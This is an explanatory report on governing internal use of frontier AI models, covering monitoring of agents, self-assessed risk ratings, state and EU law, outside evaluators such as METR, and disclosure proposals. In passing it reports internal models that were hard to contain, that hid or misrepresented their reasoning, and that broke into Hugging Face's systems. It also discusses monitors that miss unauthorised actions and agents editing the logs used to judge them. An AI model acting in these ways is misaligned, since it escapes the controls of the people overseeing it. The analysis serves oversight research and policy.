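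Staff may not object to stricter rules. In Lenovo's survey, 70 per cent said that stricter policies on how staff may use AI would reassure them. Enforcement looks like the bigger problem, because rules restrict little when managers ignore them. MarketingProfs reports that 57 per cent of respondents to the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about and supported their use of unapproved tools.

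The surveys cover AI tools in general, and most of that use is presumably chat. An unapproved chatbot can leak a document but cannot deploy a change. An unapproved agent on an engineer's laptop could deploy one using the engineer's credentials, so the credential rule has to apply to people's accounts as well as to approved agents. The argument barely applies to a developer's unreleased models, since staff cannot get those anywhere else and could only fall back on a weaker model.

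### The observation that would separate the two sides

Both sides accept that testing before deployment misses some problems, and that a company that sees trouble must be able to stop the agent. Both would start with a small number of users. Few people on either side would defend letting an ordinary coding agent edit the logs that others use to judge it.

Supporters and critics of wider access disagree about whether monitoring can stop a serious unauthorised action before it takes effect, even one of a kind the monitor's designers have never seen. If it can, a gateway adds little for most work. Otherwise, the company should withhold the credentials in advance, because a pause afterwards won't restore a deleted database or retract a published file.

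A developer could measure how well supervision catches serious actions before they happen. Anthropic already has one system that checks actions beforehand and another that reviews the finished work. The key measure is how many serious actions only the second system finds, especially new kinds, and whether that number falls as agents take on longer jobs. Since the second system can miss things too, outsiders would also have to stage unfamiliar misbehaviour and see what goes undetected.

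The sample would have to be large, for the same reason that the billing agent's reviewers needed 60 planted faults rather than 20. A monitor would have to catch about 300 serious actions in a row to give good evidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it replayed only a small set of known situations, and some actions still got through.

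## Who checks an organisation's own classification

Almost every safety rating comes from the organisation that wants to use the model. OpenAI's leadership decides whether a model is Critical, Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong, and a Stanford department can certify its own Moderate-rated chatbot. Even the share of serious actions that a monitor misses would usually be the company's own figure.

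Developers defend this arrangement by saying that they know their systems best. Engineers who have used a model for months on the company's own code know things that an outsider with a few weeks of API access is unlikely to find out. Only the developer can see all the logs, the training data and the plans for the next model. Developers also have secrets to protect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

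Critics answer that a company gains from rating its own models low, because a higher rating can mean paused training runs, more monitoring and a later release. This incentive can affect the result even if nobody lies. When the evidence is ambiguous, as it was for Anthropic's research thresholds, a company can get a lower rating by settling each doubtful point in its own favour.

An outside review from May 2026 partly supports the critics. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, and relied partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the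 model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's rating was therefore probably right, but the company had overstated the case for it.

### What the laws require for internal use

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in 2025, have nearly identical rules on internal use. According to Kwon and Casper, who describe the laws as of January 2026, both require a large frontier developer to:

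- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight;
- review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally";
- send the regulator a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter;
- state in any incident report whether the incident involved internal use.

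Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess the most serious risks over a model's whole life, including development. They set their own risk tiers and decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives about internal use | A confidential summary every quarter | A confidential summary every quarter | Mainly a high-level safety framework; a detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market |
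| When the developer must report a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What triggers an update | The calendar, plus criteria the developer chooses | The calendar, plus criteria the developer chooses | A material change in the model's capabilities, such as from new tools or more computing power |

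New York also requires large developers to register with the state and renew the registration every two years, so the regulator at least knows which companies to watch. California has no register, but its law, unlike New York's, gives whistleblower protection to staff who deal with critical safety risks and requires an anonymous channel through which they can report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation.

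It is less clear how far European law covers a model that never leaves the company. The AI Act applies when somebody puts a system into service, including "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model built into such a system as though it were on the market. On that reading, the act would cover most models that a developer uses internally for real work, and the developer would presumably have to provide the detailed report too. Kwon and Casper nevertheless expect that, for purely internal systems, regulators will mainly see the high-level framework. They also note that important boundaries in the act remain untested.

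Neither state law provides an independent way to check that a developer's summaries are accurate. The summaries also leave out the underlying test data, so a California regulator would have read Anthropic's conclusion about its staff survey but could not have seen the missing answer.

These duties fall on developers, so a hospital or university that buys a model has to arrange its own checks. Its security office could, for example, re-rate a sample of self-certified systems without seeing the original ratings. If the new ratings are usually higher, departments are probably rating themselves too leniently.

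### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper think these laws, together with a proposed federal one, leave three gaps through which internal systems could escape oversight.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both depend on whether a developer uses a model "extensively", but neither defines the word. Suppose 30 engineers spend two weeks using a new model to debug the code that will train its successor. That is a small group and a short time, but the work is about as sensitive as any in the company. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to the number of users, the length of use or the importance of the work.

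The Future of Life Institute recommended in 2026 that OpenAI assess internal risks before broad internal use of a model. That is the right time for the assessment, because OpenAI's framework specifically requires safeguards on internal use only for some kinds of High model. But "broad" is no clearer than "extensively". A rule based on permissions as well as the number of users would cover the 30 engineers.

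Kwon and Casper describe how an assessment can go out of date. A company assesses a system in January, and throughout February staff fine-tune it daily, connect new tools and change how they use it. By March it may be able to do far more than in January. If the company treats each change as too small to matter, it doesn't have to report any of them until the next quarterly summary. The European code has a similar weakness. It ties new assessments to changes in the model rather than to fixed dates, but the developer judges whether those changes are material.

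The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a proposed federal law, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know that the system existed. A company could run a powerful system internally for years without the government finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released it. The bill's main penalty, a ban on deployment, would not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

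Other industries rely less on companies to check themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to live monitoring data. Drug companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. An AI system whose tools change every week is harder to inspect than a nuclear plant, which is a reason to have an inspector there continuously.

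### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues try to specify what regulators and the public should be told. They list questions in four groups:

- **Capabilities.** How do internal models differ from public ones, how do they score on tests relevant to AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing do they use?
- **Usage.** Which tasks do they do, how long do they work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review?
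- **Safeguards.** What protections are in place, and has the company tried to make a model fool its monitors?
- **Governance.** Which uses are prohibited, which behaviour does the company watch for, and who has access?

Their examples of prohibited uses include self-modification of weights, autonomous release of code, unsupervised access to customer data and access to computing clusters. Knowing what a company forbids helps outsiders see whether it has considered the main ways an internal model could cause harm. They also want to know roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are and whether access is tiered, because a handful of insiders with sole use of a very capable system could misuse it.

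If a company won't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would start with four. These ask what behaviour it monitors and how it plans to respond, how far its internal models exceed its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of training-pipeline changes an expert reviews. The last question would be especially useful for judging self-modification, because an agent that edits the training pipeline can affect every later model. A company could answer it with one percentage, but would also have to explain what counts as a review.

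They recommend a report every 90 days or whenever internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. If little has changed, the new report can mostly reaffirm the previous one. They prefer regular reports to a section in the document that accompanies each new public model, because much internal work is not connected to any particular release.

The proposal addresses worries about secrecy by giving different readers different amounts of detail. The public would get a short summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive parts through the secure channels that auditors already use. A company that doesn't want to reveal how much computing power it has could publish a normalised figure showing only the trend. It could also delay publishing information about a new model's origins until a rival could no longer profit from it.

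A description of how a company trains a model to behave well will generally not help anybody attack it. Details of a monitoring system might help a human attacker or a misaligned model, so only trusted readers should see them.

This deals reasonably well with commercial secrets and security. It can't remove the risk to a company's reputation, because a regulator who reads an honest report may conclude that the safeguards are poor. Charnock and colleagues accept this, and argue that a company benefits from finding such weaknesses early. They also mention the risk that a company will examine itself less closely if it has to publish what it finds.

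The larger difficulty is checking whether the reports are true. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because the reports leave a written record that regulators can use later. That record may deter false statements, but it does less to deter accurate statements that omit the company's doubts, as Anthropic's August risk report showed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

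From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and staff surveys. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, which showed how far internal use was ahead of public releases. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased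 models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

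Reasonable methods of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling, so a company choosing its own method could defend an answer on either side of the threshold without misstating any scores. This is a strong reason to have somebody else choose the method, or at least to choose it before the results come in.

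METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects that researchers also need computing power for experiments, and that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more of it. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45.

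If AI makes the research staff four times as productive, progress in this model speeds up by a factor of about 2.1 (4 to the power 0.55). If the company also quadruples its research compute, progress speeds up fourfold, but part of that speedup comes from the extra compute. Tadepalli estimates that AI then accounts for less than half of it.

The objection may not change Anthropic's classification, because the company's threshold requires only that automation plausibly caused the acceleration. But it matters for regulation, because if research compute is responsible for much of the speed-up, limiting that compute would slow AI progress more than expected from METR's figure.

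METR reviewed the August risk report and found that Anthropic had understated how much AI was accelerating research. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", but left that sentence out of the public version.

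Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below two. But METR calculated 1.97 from the company's figures, which is only 1.5 per cent below the threshold, and the measurement is far less precise than that. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In both this review and its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low and mainly disputed how Anthropic presented the evidence. The two reviews therefore don't show that the company put anyone in danger by rating a model too low.

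Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts included METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks was also missing.

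Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and read only the public version. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Other readers can't properly test that conclusion without the redacted evidence. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even seeing it might not settle the question.

### The terms on which evaluators work

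An outside check is worth more if the evaluator can see a lot and publish what it finds. Developers granted METR quite different terms during 2026.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had API access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards and one that showed the model's raw reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

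In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) checked another part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes to the review after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

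| Review | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, its raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire | Approval of the published account |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Publication and redactions; it used neither power |
| Anthropic's research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redactions, which removed most of the key evidence |

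METR saw more of the company in the November review than in any other, but the public version of that review was also the most heavily redacted. The more confidential information an evaluator sees, the more the company will want to remove from the published review. Readers then have to rely on the evaluator's judgement about evidence they cannot examine, so the evaluator's independence becomes more important.

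On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto publication of their conclusions, though it can require some sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. OpenAI followed with embedded assessors in November.

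OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) supports outside assessment as a way to validate the company's safety claims and guard against blind spots. An assessor on site can also find faults that no one would think to test for from outside, such as an agent whose credentials have become broader than its safety case assumes. A quarterly summary would not mention such a change if the company itself had missed it.

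Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR reports that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to decline the audit.

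Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. The assessment found that Anthropic had understated its progress, just as the company was preparing to sell shares, which is some evidence that METR's staff can reach unwelcome conclusions. Gyges's point about authority has held up better. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR is there because Anthropic allows it. METR also depends on AI companies for access, though not on just one, since it lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners.

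Staffing is also a limit. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and six people can examine only a tiny sample. They could still test the company's monitors by planting misbehaviour and seeing what they miss, which takes far fewer people than reading the logs. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, believes that an evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could then check the first team's results by repeating its tests.

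Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, but would like Congress to see the full version and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. Someone without a commercial interest in secrecy would then decide what to hide. However, legislators would need technical help to interpret the material, and each additional reader would make it more likely to reach competitors.

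### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who feel able to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied firing them for speaking out.

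The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said more specifically that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job.

The public accounts don't establish who is right, because they don't include exactly what information the researchers shared. The two sides may agree about some of the facts. An employee can have a duty to speak to an evaluator and still share information that company policy forbids sharing. If that happened here, OpenAI had a legitimate complaint about confidentiality, but its remaining staff could still reasonably conclude that speaking frankly to evaluators had become risky.

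That effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. An employee who isn't sure where the line is will probably tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator can't know what was left out. A developer could reduce the problem by agreeing written rules with each evaluator before work starts, including which subjects staff may discuss freely and who decides doubtful cases. It would help if the person deciding those cases did not work for the team under review. California's whistleblower protection covers some safety staff, but it is a poor substitute for such rules, because most of the useful conversations with an evaluator are about ordinary work in which nobody has yet found anything wrong.

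### Keeping the strongest models internal

The dispute over internal use became more urgent in November 2026, when Axios published *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026). Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believed these could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it.

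Some staff believe the problem can be fixed, while others think the companies should stop training new models. Another proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders could not use the models but would benefit from the resulting products and research, such as solutions to scientific problems.

The best argument for restricting models to internal use is that it keeps them away from malicious users. A criminal can't misuse a hacking model that only a few hundred vetted employees can reach. A company can also stop an internal model more easily than one that thousands of customers have built into their own systems, and safety researchers have time to work on the model before anyone outside depends on it.

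Keeping a model internal does much less about a model that misbehaves unprompted. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and pointed to a recent model whose training it had delayed to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

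The evidence supports Anthropic on the main point, since the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were running in an internal test. If a company uses an internal model to build later ones, a fault in that model can also reach the public through a successor, even if the original is never released.

A permanent internal-only policy would also remove several outside checks. When a company releases a model, customers report faults, independent researchers test it and journalists write about what goes wrong. Both state laws require a developer to publish a transparency report before it makes a new frontier model available to others, but not if it only uses the model internally. The regulator would still receive a confidential quarterly summary, provided the developer's risk assessments covered the model, but the public might not learn that the model existed.

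Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. That conflict remains when a model is kept internal, because a model that speeds up research can be worth a lot to a company even if it never sells access. The same executives would decide how widely staff could use the model and how much to disclose about it, and fewer outsiders would be in a position to object.
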